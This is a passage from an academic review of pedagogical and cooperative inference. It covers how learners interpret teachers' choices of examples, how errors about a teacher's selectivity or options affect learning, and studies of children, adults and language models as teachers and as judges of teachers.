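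A speaker with a horizon of one often just names a mushroom to pick. She may also exaggerate, for instance calling spots very valuable because that leads the listener to the right mushroom in the current patch, even if the claim is false elsewhere. Speakers with a horizon above two always described features, and their descriptions were useful in other patches.

A pragmatic listener that knew the speaker's horizon earned more in future patches than a literal one. The gain was largest when the horizon was short, because the listener could then discount statements the speaker made only to help with the current patch. But when the speaker's horizon was one and the listener assumed a longer one, the listener overgeneralised and did worse than the literal listener. A listener that inferred the horizon together with the rewards drew more cautious conclusions and avoided this loss. All the speakers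 were simulated, so the result shows that the mistake can hurt performance, but not how often it would happen with human speakers.

### A robot that the person can steer

In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac gave the most direct reply to Milli and Dragan. They argue that a pedagogical robot responds more strongly to what a person does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and that this gives her more control over the result. Their block-building example lets readers compare the two positions.

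Two blocks are in place, and the person and the robot each add one. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the sides, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose people want the wide shape 20 per cent of the time and the robot knows this. After the person puts a block at the side, a literal robot gives the wide shape a probability of 1/3, so it puts its own block on top.

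A pedagogical robot interprets a block at the side as a request for the wide shape and a block on top as a request for the tall one. A person who is teaching chooses blocks the same way, but a literal person who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start with either block, because both belong in it. If neither player makes mistakes, the average scores are as follows.

| Person | Pedagogical robot | Literal robot |
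|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Just building | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The scores follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pedagogical robot gains 0.4 over the literal robot if the person is teaching and loses 0.4 if she is not, so it does better on average if she is more likely than not to be teaching. The break-even probability depends on how often people want the wide shape. It is 78 per cent if they want it 10 per cent of the time, and 14 per cent if they want it 30 per cent of the time. If they want it more than a third of the time, both robots interpret the side block the same way and score equally.

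Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right that the pedagogical robot gives a person more control. She can get either shape from it by choosing the right first block, but she cannot get the wide shape from the literal robot. However, the table shows what she actually gets, and if she does not know that her first block is a signal, she will sometimes ask for the wrong shape by accident.

Which of these matters more depends on whether she can see the mistake and try again. If she builds with the robot every day, she may soon learn to start on top when she wants the tall shape, but she can't learn this if the robot watches her once and then acts alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their argument with calculations on the block task but did not test it with people, so how quickly users would learn the code is unknown.

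## How small errors about the other party affect learning

The robots in Milli and Dragan's tests were sometimes wrong about whether the person was teaching at all. A learner can also make a smaller error, correctly assuming that it has a teacher but slightly misjudging how selective she is. In the example with items a and b, a learner that assumes a selectivity of α = 4 when the teacher's is 3 has a log loss 0.007 nats higher than if it had known the true value. If the teacher picks at random, the same assumption raises the loss by 0.634 nats, about 90 times as much.

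That small example covers only one mild error. Shafto and several colleagues have studied more generally how such errors affect a teacher and a learner who reason about each other.

### Teaching as a table

Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, put the recursion into a table with a row for each example and a column for each hypothesis. In the simplest version, a cell holds 1 if the example fits the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing each row by its total gives a learner's beliefs after each example. Dividing each column by its total gives the probability that a teacher of each hypothesis shows each example. Repeating the two divisions leads to the fixed point, where another round changes nothing. Wang and colleagues call this state cooperative inference, and mathematicians call the procedure Sinkhorn scaling.

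In this example, h1 contains only item a, h2 contains both a and b, the prior odds are even, and α = 1.

| Step | a under h1 | a under h2 | b under h1 | b under h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Divide rows (learner) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Divide columns (teacher) | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Divide rows (learner) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Divide columns (teacher) | 1 | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 |
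| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The recursion reached this same limit earlier, where a always means h1 and b always means h2. The intermediate steps differ because this table starts from a learner who only checks which hypotheses fit. Wang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges for every table with no empty row or column.

### An error in the wrong cell

Repeatedly dividing rows and columns changes the numbers in the table but not their cross ratio, which is the product of the cells pairing a with h1 and b with h2, divided by the product of the cells pairing a with h2 and b with h1. Each product corresponds to one complete code, a way of giving every hypothesis its own example, and the limit of this process depends only on the ratio of the two products.

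This makes some errors harmless at any size. The cell for a under h2 could hold 100 instead of 1 without changing the limit, because the reversed code also requires a nonzero value in the cell for b under h1, which holds 0.

An error in that other cell makes the learner less certain. Suppose the learner wrongly thinks that b fits h1 very slightly, and puts 0.01 there instead of 0. The cross ratio is now 100, so the limit has to be a table with p on one diagonal and 1 − p on the other, where p²/(1 − p)² = 100. This gives p = 10/11, so an error of 0.01 reduces the learner's confidence from 100 to about 91 per cent. An error of 0.0001 would reduce it to about 99 per cent.

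Wang and colleagues use Sinkhorn's proof that the limit is continuous, so the damage shrinks to zero as the error does. They also point out that the damage can exceed any fixed multiple of the error. In this example the damage is roughly the square root of the error, which is much larger than the error when the error is small.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, extend the continuity result to errors in the priors over examples and hypotheses. They also prove that the limit changes smoothly when the errors leave the table's zeros in place, so a pair that discovers a mismatch can approximately correct its strategies without starting again.

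Their own appendix has a sharper warning. The teacher's table has three examples and three hypotheses:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Example 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only one complete code is possible, with example 1 for h1, 2 for h2 and 3 for h3, so teaching should never fail. But if the learner's table has 0.1 instead of 0 for example 3 under h1, a second code becomes possible, in which example 1 means h2, 2 means h3 and 3 means h1. The product of its table entries is 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, compared with 1 for the teacher's code. The learner therefore prefers the wrong code, and its average belief in the true hypothesis falls from 1 to 0.41. Even an error of 0.001 would lower it to 0.76.

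Greater selectivity makes this worse. In this model α is an exponent on the cells of the starting table, so at α = 2 the second code is favoured by 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, and the learner's belief in the truth falls to 0.32. (The paper gives 0.25, which does not follow from its table.) At α = 4 the belief is 0.19, and it approaches zero as α grows. But a larger α strengthens the preference for whichever code the learner's table favours. If the error were 0.01, the wrong code's product would be only 0.3, and raising α from 1 to 4 would increase the learner's belief in the truth from 0.60 to 0.83.

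The loss from disagreement grew as α rose in simulations with random tables of 50 examples and 50 hypotheses, where the two parties' tables differed in 30 per cent of the cells. In other simulations, pairs who reasoned to the limit lost less when their tables differed than pairs who stopped after one round, and the advantage grew with the size of the table. Wang and colleagues give a reason for part of this. At the limit, the teacher's plan is the same whether she starts from a learner who takes examples literally or from one who already expects teaching, so a mistake about that does no harm. The benefit requires both parties to reason to the limit, but in the description game that Zaslavsky and colleagues analysed, the standard model fitted people best after a single round.

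### Several lessons in a row

A teacher usually gives more than one example and can adjust to what the learner has picked up. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020) repeat the scaling before every example, with the learner's current beliefs as the new prior. The teacher tracks those beliefs by doing the learner's calculation herself.

The paper proves that the learner's beliefs converge on the truth if the teacher and learner share a table and a starting prior. In simulations with random tables, the cooperative learner also converged faster on average than a literal Bayesian learner at every table size tried.

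The results on stability are simulations and a conjecture. Wang and colleagues first gave the learner a starting prior that differed from the one the teacher attributed to it. They ran 10,000 teaching sequences for each of many such mismatches, with three or four hypotheses, and recorded how often the learner ended up at the truth. From these runs they conjecture that the success rate is above

1 − (size of the error) / (the teacher's estimate of the learner's prior for the truth)

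With an error of 0.02 and a prior of 1/4, for instance, the learner would succeed more than 92 per cent of the time.

A literal Bayesian learner recovers from any prior that gives the truth some chance, because it keeps receiving evidence, but a cooperative learner may not. Once the teacher calculates that the learner is certain, all examples seem equally good to her, so she picks at random. If the learner is really only 95 per cent sure of the truth, it still treats these random examples as chosen to teach it, and its beliefs drift until it is certain of one hypothesis. There is about a 95 per cent chance that this hypothesis is true, and otherwise the learner ends up certain of a falsehood.

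Wang and colleagues also altered one column of the learner's table at a time. The success rate changed gradually, but much faster in some directions than in others.

The last test uses a grid three squares high and five wide, with possible goals A and B in the top corners. The teacher starts in the middle of the bottom row, and each move is more valuable the closer it leaves her to the goal. The size of the difference depends on the discount factor γ, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of distance. Teacher and learner share everything except γ, where the learner is off by 0.1, too high or too low with equal probability. After two moves, the beliefs of both the literal and the cooperative learner were still close to what the teacher expected, but the cooperative learner's were further from it.

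For example, suppose the true γ is 0.5 and the teacher goes left and then up on her way to A.

| Learner's γ | Literal learner's belief in A | Cooperative learner's belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The cooperative learner's belief is off by 0.08 on average and the literal learner's by 0.06. The second move would take the teacher closer to either goal, but the cooperative learner learns more from it than the literal learner does, because a teacher of B would by then have wanted to correct the impression left by the first move. A wrong number can therefore affect the cooperative learner's belief more. Averaged over the two errors, though, it still believes more strongly in the truth (0.85 against 0.80).

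These results are reassuring about one kind of mistake, in which both parties follow the same procedure, each knows that the other does, and they differ only in the numbers they put into it. Someone crossing a garden with no thought of teaching follows a different procedure, and no small change to the numbers turns one procedure into the other. Continuity also guarantees only that some error is small enough to be harmless, and in the table with three hypotheses, an error of 0.001 was not small enough.

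### Reading a gap as a decision

*Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) has a result that seems to point the other way. People decide one after another whether, say, a product is worth buying. Each has some private evidence and sees some of the earlier decisions, selected by a website that might, for example, list purchases but not the visitors who bought nothing.

Selective display does no lasting harm if everyone knows exactly how it works. If the site lists every purchase and no refusals, later visitors can infer a refusal from each gap in the list and reconstruct everything that happened. Zhao proves that under fairly general conditions the chance of a wrong decision then shrinks to zero, provided that private evidence is occasionally very strong.

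Zhao proves that if the site omits a share δ of purchases while visitors believe it lists them all, learning fails, however small δ is. When the site omits a purchase, the next visitor mistakes the gap for a refusal. She assumes that a sensible person saw all the earlier purchases and still declined, so that person must have had strong evidence against the product. Even after a long run of purchases, her belief that the product is good drops to one half or lower, and she declines if her private evidence also points against it.

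Here, "fails" means that the error rate never reaches zero. Zhao proves that the rate is at least δ times the chance that a visitor's private evidence points the wrong way. If the site drops 1 per cent of purchases and private evidence misleads 30 per cent of people, at least 0.3 per cent of visitors to a good product will wrongly decline, for ever. The real rate may be higher, since everyone who is misled into declining leaves a genuine gap in the purchase record for the next visitor. The lower bound shrinks along with δ, so the result does not contradict the continuity theorems. Zhao notes that it leaves open whether a given display rule tolerates small enough errors.

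The setting also differs from teaching, because nobody chooses what to show for the visitors' benefit and the visitors pass their mistakes down an endless line. But visitors treat an absence as evidence, as the taught children did with the squeaking toy. As in the tables, the harm arises because a party gives zero probability to something that is merely rare. A visitor who allowed for the occasional dropped purchase would not treat a gap as proof.

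### The options a person had

As Jeon and colleagues warned, an IRL program has to supply the set of options itself. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when it gets the set wrong. Some kinds of mistake made no difference on average, but others were extremely harmful and led the robot to believe the opposite of what it should have.

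Suppose a robot is learning whether a person prefers tea or coffee. Her favourite is worth 2 points to her, the other 1 and water 0, and she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If all three are on offer, each time she takes coffee should raise the odds that she prefers it by a factor of 2.7. If the tea has run out, the factor should be only 1.2, because she would usually take coffee over water whichever drink she preferred. If the robot starts at even odds and doesn't notice that the tea has run out, then after she takes coffee on five mornings it will put the odds that she prefers coffee at 148 to 1, even though she may prefer tea.

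This mistake misleads pedagogical learners more than literal ones. Suppose a teacher has only item a available. She will show it whichever hypothesis is true, so the learner's belief should stay at 1/2. A literal learner moves to 2/3, and a pedagogical learner that assumes α = 4 moves to 82/83.

### Which wrong models still give the right reward

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a wrong model of behaviour is harmless. They assumed that the learner knows exactly how the person behaves in every state. They counted the model as harmless if every reward function that explains this behaviour under the model is equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand.

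A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can assume the wrong β and still rank every way of behaving correctly. If someone takes one action 7.4 times as often as another, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers a difference in value of 2 points, and one that assumes β = 2 infers 1 point. Changing β scales all the differences by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. If the learner only needs to know the best way to behave, the model can be much less accurate. The person's most frequent action in each state only has to be the best one, however she distributes her mistakes.

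People can violate even that condition when they teach. On the coloured tiles, they looped back over safe squares when the best move for the task was to go on to the goal.

By Skalse and Abate's test, none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, however slight the error. Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between 9 points now and a prize worth 10 points one step later. A learner that assumes γ = 0.8 will infer that the prize is worth 11.25 points, and would give up 11 points for it if both were available at once. In the grid experiment, the same kind of error only made the learner somewhat more or less sure, because there were just two goals and A stayed ahead under both predictions. With an open-ended set of reward functions, the error can change which reward the learner infers. The test is pass or fail, however, so a model that fails it may still be only slightly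 wrong about the reward.

### Teachers who expect a perfect learner

The teacher can also be wrong about the learner. Most work on machine teaching assumes that a learner can always tell whether an example fits a hypothesis. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops that assumption. In one example, a teacher wants to convey "numbers ending in 7" and rule out "prime numbers". She could show 27 as a match, but a learner who takes 27 for a prime one time in ten will sometimes fail to rule out the primes. Showing 13 as a non-match is safer if the learner almost always recognizes 13 as prime.

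One worked example has two possible rules. The first covers only item 1, and the second, which is the true one, covers only item 2. The learner misjudges whether an item fits a rule 10 per cent of the time for item 1 and 20 per cent of the time for item 2. For a learner who never misjudged the items, "item 2 belongs" and "item 1 does not belong" would be equally good lessons.

The table gives the chance that the learner singles out the true rule. A prudent learner picks the rule that seems to fit the most examples. A naive learner drops a rule the first time it seems to fail.

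| Lesson | Prudent learner | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Item 2 belongs | 64% | 64% |
| Item 1 does not belong | 81% | 81% |
| Both | 89% | 71% |

The figures for the prudent learner are from the paper, and those for the naive learner follow from the same error rates. A second example helps the prudent learner but hurts the naive one, because it gives the naive learner another chance to throw out the right answer. Telle and colleagues prove that if the error rate for an example is the same under every rule and below one half, more examples never hurt a prudent learner.

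The researchers then tested a small language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, because stronger models made almost no mistakes on the task. They measured how often it was wrong about whether 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17 divides each number up to 1,000. Next they tried to teach it one of the five divisors by showing it a single number divisible by that divisor and none of the other four. When they chose numbers on which the model made few divisibility mistakes, it usually named the right divisor every time, and its failure rate always stayed below 10%. With other numbers that were in theory equally informative, it often failed more than half the time and occasionally every time. When the lesson needed two numbers, one that the divisor divides and one that it doesn't, the model failed more often, and its divisibility mistakes predicted the failures less well.

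A pedagogical learner would need to know that its teacher was choosing examples for ease as well as for information. Otherwise it might read a meaning into her avoiding 27, when she only thought it was hard. The teacher also needs to know which examples the learner finds hard. Telle and colleagues measured this by asking the model about 5,000 number-divisor pairs 20 times each, but someone teaching a person has to guess.

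## Learners that estimate how selective the teacher is

A learner that does not know how carefully its teacher chooses examples can treat the teacher's selectivity as one more unknown and infer it along with the answer. Instead of fixing α in advance, as Brown and Niekum did with the parameter λ, the learner gives a prior probability to each value α might have. It then applies Bayes' rule to every pairing of a hypothesis with a value:

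P(h, α | d) ∝ P(d | h, α) P(h) P(α)

The learner sums the results over all values of α to get its belief in each hypothesis, and over all hypotheses to get its belief about the teacher.

### What hedging gains and costs

In the example with items a and b, a learner might think the teacher is equally likely to be selective (α = 4) or to pick at random among the consistent examples. If both items belong (h2), a selective teacher shows item a with probability 1/82 and a random teacher shows it with probability 1/2, so the learner expects to see it with probability of about 0.26. If only item a belongs (h1), the learner is certain to see it. After seeing item a, the learner therefore gives h1 a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.256), or about 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a literal learner and 0.99 for a pedagogical learner.

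| Learner | Log loss with a selective teacher | Log loss with a random teacher | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 0.033 | 1.111 | 0.572 |
| Literal | 0.209 | 0.477 | 0.343 |
| Hedging | 0.124 | 0.512 | 0.318 |

The hedging learner comes second with either teacher, and it does best on average if the two kinds are equally common. With a random teacher it loses only 0.035 nats more than the literal learner. Its confidence is limited because the teacher might be random. Even if it believed that selective teachers of h2 never show a, it would still put the probability of seeing a under h2 at 0.25, so one example could not raise its belief in h1 above 0.80.

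Hedging between kinds of teacher helps only if the learner's models of them are reasonably accurate. Using a mixture of two teacher models did not help Milli and Dragan's robot when it learned from real demonstrations.

### A careless teacher or a small concept

The example also changes the learner's estimate of whether its teacher is selective. Seeing b raises the probability of a selective teacher from 0.50 to 0.66, because a selective teacher of h2 nearly always shows b. Seeing a lowers it to 0.40.

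The drop is small because a has two possible explanations. Both items may belong and the teacher did not bother to pick the better example, or only a may belong, in which case even the most careful teacher would have had to show it. This is an identification problem, meaning that different combinations of causes predict the same data. If h1 is true, further examples of the same concept do not help, since every teacher can only show a.

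The learner can avoid the problem by judging the teacher on a concept it already knows. Suppose it knows that both items belong to the concept and watches the teacher pick one example for a novice. If she picks a, the probability that she is selective falls from 0.50 to about 0.02, compared with 0.40 if the learner did not know the concept. If she then shows the learner one example, a, from a new concept of the same form, the learner gives h1 a probability of 0.67, almost the same as a literal learner would. If she had instead shown b to five novices in a row, the learner would be 97 per cent sure that she was selective, and the same example would bring its belief in h1 to 0.97.

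Estimating how selective the teacher is becomes much harder when the learner doesn't already know the answers, which is why Ho and colleagues' unsure observer learned so little from the tile routes about who was teaching.

### Trusting people who name things correctly

Children often have to judge a speaker while learning from them. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) models a child who hears an adult name an unfamiliar object and has to infer the object's real name, whether the adult knows it and whether the adult wants to help. In the model, a knowledgeable adult believes the right name, and an ignorant one believes a random name. The adult then chooses a word by the rule from the teaching model, with the exponent α set to 1 if the adult wants the child to share their belief and −1 if not.

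A learner that allows for a misleading teacher can lose all the benefit of pedagogical reasoning. In the example with a and b, a misleading teacher of h2 with α = −4 shows a with probability 81/82. A learner that thinks α = 4 and α = −4 equally likely expects a with probability 1/2 under h2, so it ends up at 2/3, the same as a literal learner.

Shafto and colleagues compared their model with four published studies of preschoolers. In one, children heard two adults name familiar things such as a ball or a shoe, one more accurately than the other, and then chose which adult to ask about a new object. In another, they chose between their own preschool teacher and a stranger. In a third, they chose between a majority and a lone dissenter. Four-year-olds preferred the accurate adult, stopped relying on their teacher if she got familiar names wrong, and sided with the majority.

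The remaining study, by Mascaro and Sperber, directly tested how children respond to an informant's intentions. A puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds always followed its advice at first. After the experimenter told them the puppet was a big liar, they chose the other cup about 77 per cent of the time. Three-year-olds believed the puppet both before and after they were told it was a liar.

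The model fit the four-year-olds' choices best with a prior of 0.6 that a stranger is helpful and 0.6 that a stranger is knowledgeable, and its predictions then correlated with those choices at 0.82. This evidence is decent but not overwhelming, since Shafto and colleagues set the priors for the familiar teacher and the liar by hand, and the overall correlation fell to 0.72 and 0.63 when they fitted the other two studies one at a time.

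For three-year-olds, the best-fitting prior for helpfulness was 0.9. That would explain why the word "liar" made no difference to them, although Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that the children may not have known what it meant.

*Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) uses a later version of the model, which assumes four possible names for each object. A helpful speaker always says the name they believe is right, and an unhelpful one always says a different name. If an adult calls a ball a shoe, the probability that the adult is being helpful drops from 0.6 to 0.33 with the four-year-olds' priors, but only from 0.9 to 0.75 with the three-year-olds' prior for helpfulness. In the second case, the child mostly concludes that the adult doesn't know the word.

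The identification problem also arises here. An ignorant speaker gives the right name one time in four whether they want to help or to mislead, because a speaker who wants to mislead can reject a wrong guess and happen to say the true name instead. Eaves and Shafto point out that this makes it hard to tell whether someone who does not know the answer means well.

They applied the model to 24 conditions from 11 studies, with participants aged from eight months to adulthood. Beliefs about other people's helpfulness changed clearly with age, but beliefs about their knowledge did not. Because the model had four adjustable parameters for each condition, a close fit to each result is less informative than the trend with age. Landrum, Eaves and Shafto (2015) also explained trust in terms of knowledge and helpfulness.

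### Judging a teacher who leaves things out

A child who knows the word "ball" can immediately notice a wrong label, but an unselective teacher is harder to detect because everything she shows is true.

In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds found out what a toy did and then watched a puppet teach a learner who didn't know the toy by showing one function. The toy had only that function for some children and three more for others. The puppet's demonstration was the same in both cases, but children rated the puppet much lower when it had left functions out (a difference of 1.1 standard deviations).

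In a further experiment, the puppet again showed one function, this time of a new toy. Six-year-olds explored this toy more widely if the puppet had left out functions of the earlier one. They had apparently judged the teacher using a toy they understood, then used that judgment to interpret a lesson about one they didn't, as the learner does after watching a teacher show a to a novice. This is the best evidence here that people carry an estimate of selectivity from one lesson to the next.

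Younger children find the judgement harder. In *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018), children watched videos of two puppets, each of which demonstrated one function of a toy to Elmo. One toy had a single function and the other had four. The children then rated each puppet from 0 to 20. The 28 six- and seven-year-olds told the puppets apart whichever they saw first. The 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only if they first saw the fully informative puppet, whose toy had one function.

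When Gweon and Asaba instead asked 32 four-year-olds to choose between the two puppets after seeing both, 72 per cent preferred the informative one, regardless of the order (Stanford News, 2017). Younger children may therefore understand what good teaching is but have trouble thinking, unprompted, of what a teacher could have shown. Yet even two-year-olds explore less after a complete lesson. Children seem to treat what a teacher leaves out as evidence several years before they can reliably identify teachers whose omissions are weak evidence.

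Adults make finer distinctions. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, wrote down how an observer could estimate α from a lesson. A teacher who knows a set of functions f shows a selection d with probability

P(d | f, α) ∝ exp(α × value of d to the learner − cost of showing d)

and the observer applies Bayes' rule to α, because f is already known. Suppose each function is worth 4 to the learner and costs 1 to show, and the teacher may show any selection, including none. The rule then amounts to a separate decision about each function. A teacher with α = 0 shows it 27 per cent of the time, and one with α = 1 shows it 95 per cent of the time. If a teacher knows one function and shows it, the odds that α is 1 and not 0 go up by a factor of 3.5. If he knows four and shows only one, they go down by a factor of about 1,000.

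Bass and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 adults, who saw cartoons about a gadget with four buttons. Two buttons were useful (the gadget spoke the time or the weather) and two were not (it beeped or said "hello!"). A character explored the gadget, found one, two or all four functions, and then showed some or all of those to someone else. Each person rated the teaching in one of the 15 resulting conditions on a seven-point scale.

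People rated teachers higher when they showed more functions and more useful ones. When two teachers showed the same two functions, people preferred the one who knew no others. Which two functions a teacher showed affected the ratings only if the teacher knew others and left them out. The model's estimates of teacher quality, with two parameters fitted to the data, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation between the 15 average ratings. Bass and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, about 30 per cent of those recruited, so the ratings come from fairly careful readers.

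People did not fully excuse a teacher's ignorance until questions about what he knew and meant reminded them of it. They rated the teacher, answered the questions, then rated him again. On average, ratings rose 0.77 points for teachers who had shown the only function they knew and fell 0.12 points for those who had shown one of four.

In these studies, the people judging the teacher could estimate selectivity because the experimenters had made sure they knew what the toy did and had good information about what the teacher knew. A learner on its first lesson has neither kind of information.

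### Language models as teachers, and as judges of teachers

A learner taught by a program needs some idea of how programs choose what to teach. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave language models a task they had earlier given to people. A learner moves down a network of circles worth different numbers of points without knowing all the links. The teacher sees the whole network and the route the learner took, and may reveal one link. In the example from the instructions, a learner earns 4 points because it does not know about a link to a circle worth 3. Revealing that link raises its score to 6, while revealing a link to a worthless circle changes nothing.

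A Bayesian teacher uses the learner's route to infer which links they probably don't know, then reveals the one that should help most. A simpler strategy is to reveal a link between high-scoring circles. Harootonian and colleagues fitted both strategies, and several others, to 40 choices by each simulated teacher. The Bayesian strategy best explained the choices of most of the language models. The models also tended to do well or badly on the same networks as people did, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.89 for seven models. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier.

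People's scores fell into two clusters. Harootonian and colleagues attribute this to some people reasoning about the learner and others using a shortcut. Most language models scored near the better group. A prior split between careful and careless teachers would therefore describe the people in this task fairly well, but a learner could reasonably expect more care from most of the models.

However, no learner in the study estimates how selective its teacher is. Harootonian and colleagues, who knew every link, made that estimate themselves by fitting a parameter to each teacher for how consistently it picked the option its strategy rated best. They also warn that a program can match the Bayesian pattern without representing what the learner knows. One result supports this warning. Human teachers improved when prompted to mark three links the learner probably didn't know before choosing one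 to reveal, and they still taught better after the prompts stopped. The language models marked sensible links but did not reliably teach better, and sometimes taught worse.

The reverse skill is judging a teacher or adviser. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how language models respond to advice, summarises research on people in which a Bayesian model of the adviser best captured how much weight listeners gave to advice. It also cites a finding that listeners are not on guard against speakers who exploit how listeners reason about them. A pedagogical learner can be manipulated in this way, because someone who knows how it interprets omissions can mislead it without showing it anything false.

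*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge a teacher's intent. As specified, its learner does what this section describes. It does not know whether the teacher meant to teach, how much she cares about the pupil's understanding or what she stands to gain, so it averages over the possibilities.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are not reliable enough to build on. They report that a prompt based on their model brought a language model's answers into close agreement with people's (a correlation of 0.958), but their main text does not describe the participants or how their judgements were collected. They do not name the language model. They also plot learning curves for a method that involves no training, and cite work on computer networks that is unrelated to teaching.

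The programs also reportedly changed their translations less after a teacher's deliberate correction than after an accidental glimpse of her own attempt, even when teacher and pupil shared a goal. Chen and colleagues call this the best possible behaviour. The result would be odd if it were sound, because a learner that trusted a cooperative teacher would have reason to change more after the deliberate correction.

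### Telling the teacher, or asking her

A learner can also reduce how much the teacher's selectivity matters. In the example with a and b, a learner that has seen a could report that it leans towards h1. If h1 is wrong, even a teacher who chose carelessly can see the mistake and show b. Or the learner could ask whether b belongs. A truthful answer shows which hypothesis is right however selective the teacher is, because the learner picked the item.

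Mirenzi and Admoni's table-setting robot is a literal learner. When the teacher shows it a better and a worse arrangement, it rules out the reward functions that disagree with her ranking, and infers nothing from her choice of that pair over others. It therefore doesn't need to estimate how selective she is. Instead, it models what she thinks it knows, and corrects her when that belief is out of date.

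They measure in bits how far her picture of the robot's beliefs lags behind its real beliefs. Every lesson she misses adds its bits to the gap, and every true statement by the robot subtracts the bits it removes from her picture. They prove that the robot gains at least as many bits from her next lesson as she expects, minus the gap. If she expects a pair to be worth three bits and her picture is two bits behind, the robot gains at least one bit.

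In their illustration, she misses a lesson worth two bits. A statement chosen to correct her beliefs recovers both bits, while one that reports the robot's average belief recovers 0.68 bits. This calculation is exact only if each lesson rules possibilities out completely, but in their experiments the robot only made them less likely.

The robot no longer has to guess how the person chooses examples, but it now has to guess what she has understood. It assumes that she takes in each statement and updates her picture of the robot as it would itself. Mirenzi and Admoni encouraged participants to take in each statement by having them finish the sentence "The robot believes ..." before continuing, but a family member at the dinner table will not do this.

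*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) comes closest of these 2026 projects to estimating selectivity, though it estimates the teacher's attention rather than her wish to inform. A person showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but pay little attention to how near it passes to people. A literal learner would conclude that distance from people doesn't matter much. The robot in this study starts with a diagnosis of which features the person controlled well and which she neglected. An earlier method produces this diagnosis from patterns in the demonstrations. A language model also flags features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

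The robot represents its beliefs about the weight of each feature as a bell curve and edits the curve according to the diagnosis. It keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards what it seemed to learn about people, leaving a flat curve for that feature. For the apple, it uses a narrow curve around zero. It then asks the person to choose between two ways of carrying the mug, using the pair it expects to learn most from. These pairs differ in the neglected feature because the robot is uncertain about its weight. The robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

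In simulation, behaviour based on the edited beliefs was 13 per cent better than with the standard method after five questions and 11 per cent better after ten. The largest advantage, 31 per cent, came after four questions in a kitchen task with two neglected features. In a study with 12 people, the edited beliefs and the explanations each improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when the other was also used.

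Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct diagnosis in that study, so the results show the value of acting on a diagnosis, not how well a robot can make one. In the simulations, the robot relied on its own diagnosis and sometimes flagged a feature that the person had taught well. It then discarded good evidence and was at a disadvantage until the person's answers made up for the loss.

Concentrating on the neglected feature also had a drawback. When there was only one such feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. Some participants also complained that they were unsure how much priority to give it. The robot also keeps its diagnosis fixed as the answers come in, so unlike the hedging learner, it never revises its estimate of how well the person taught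 it.
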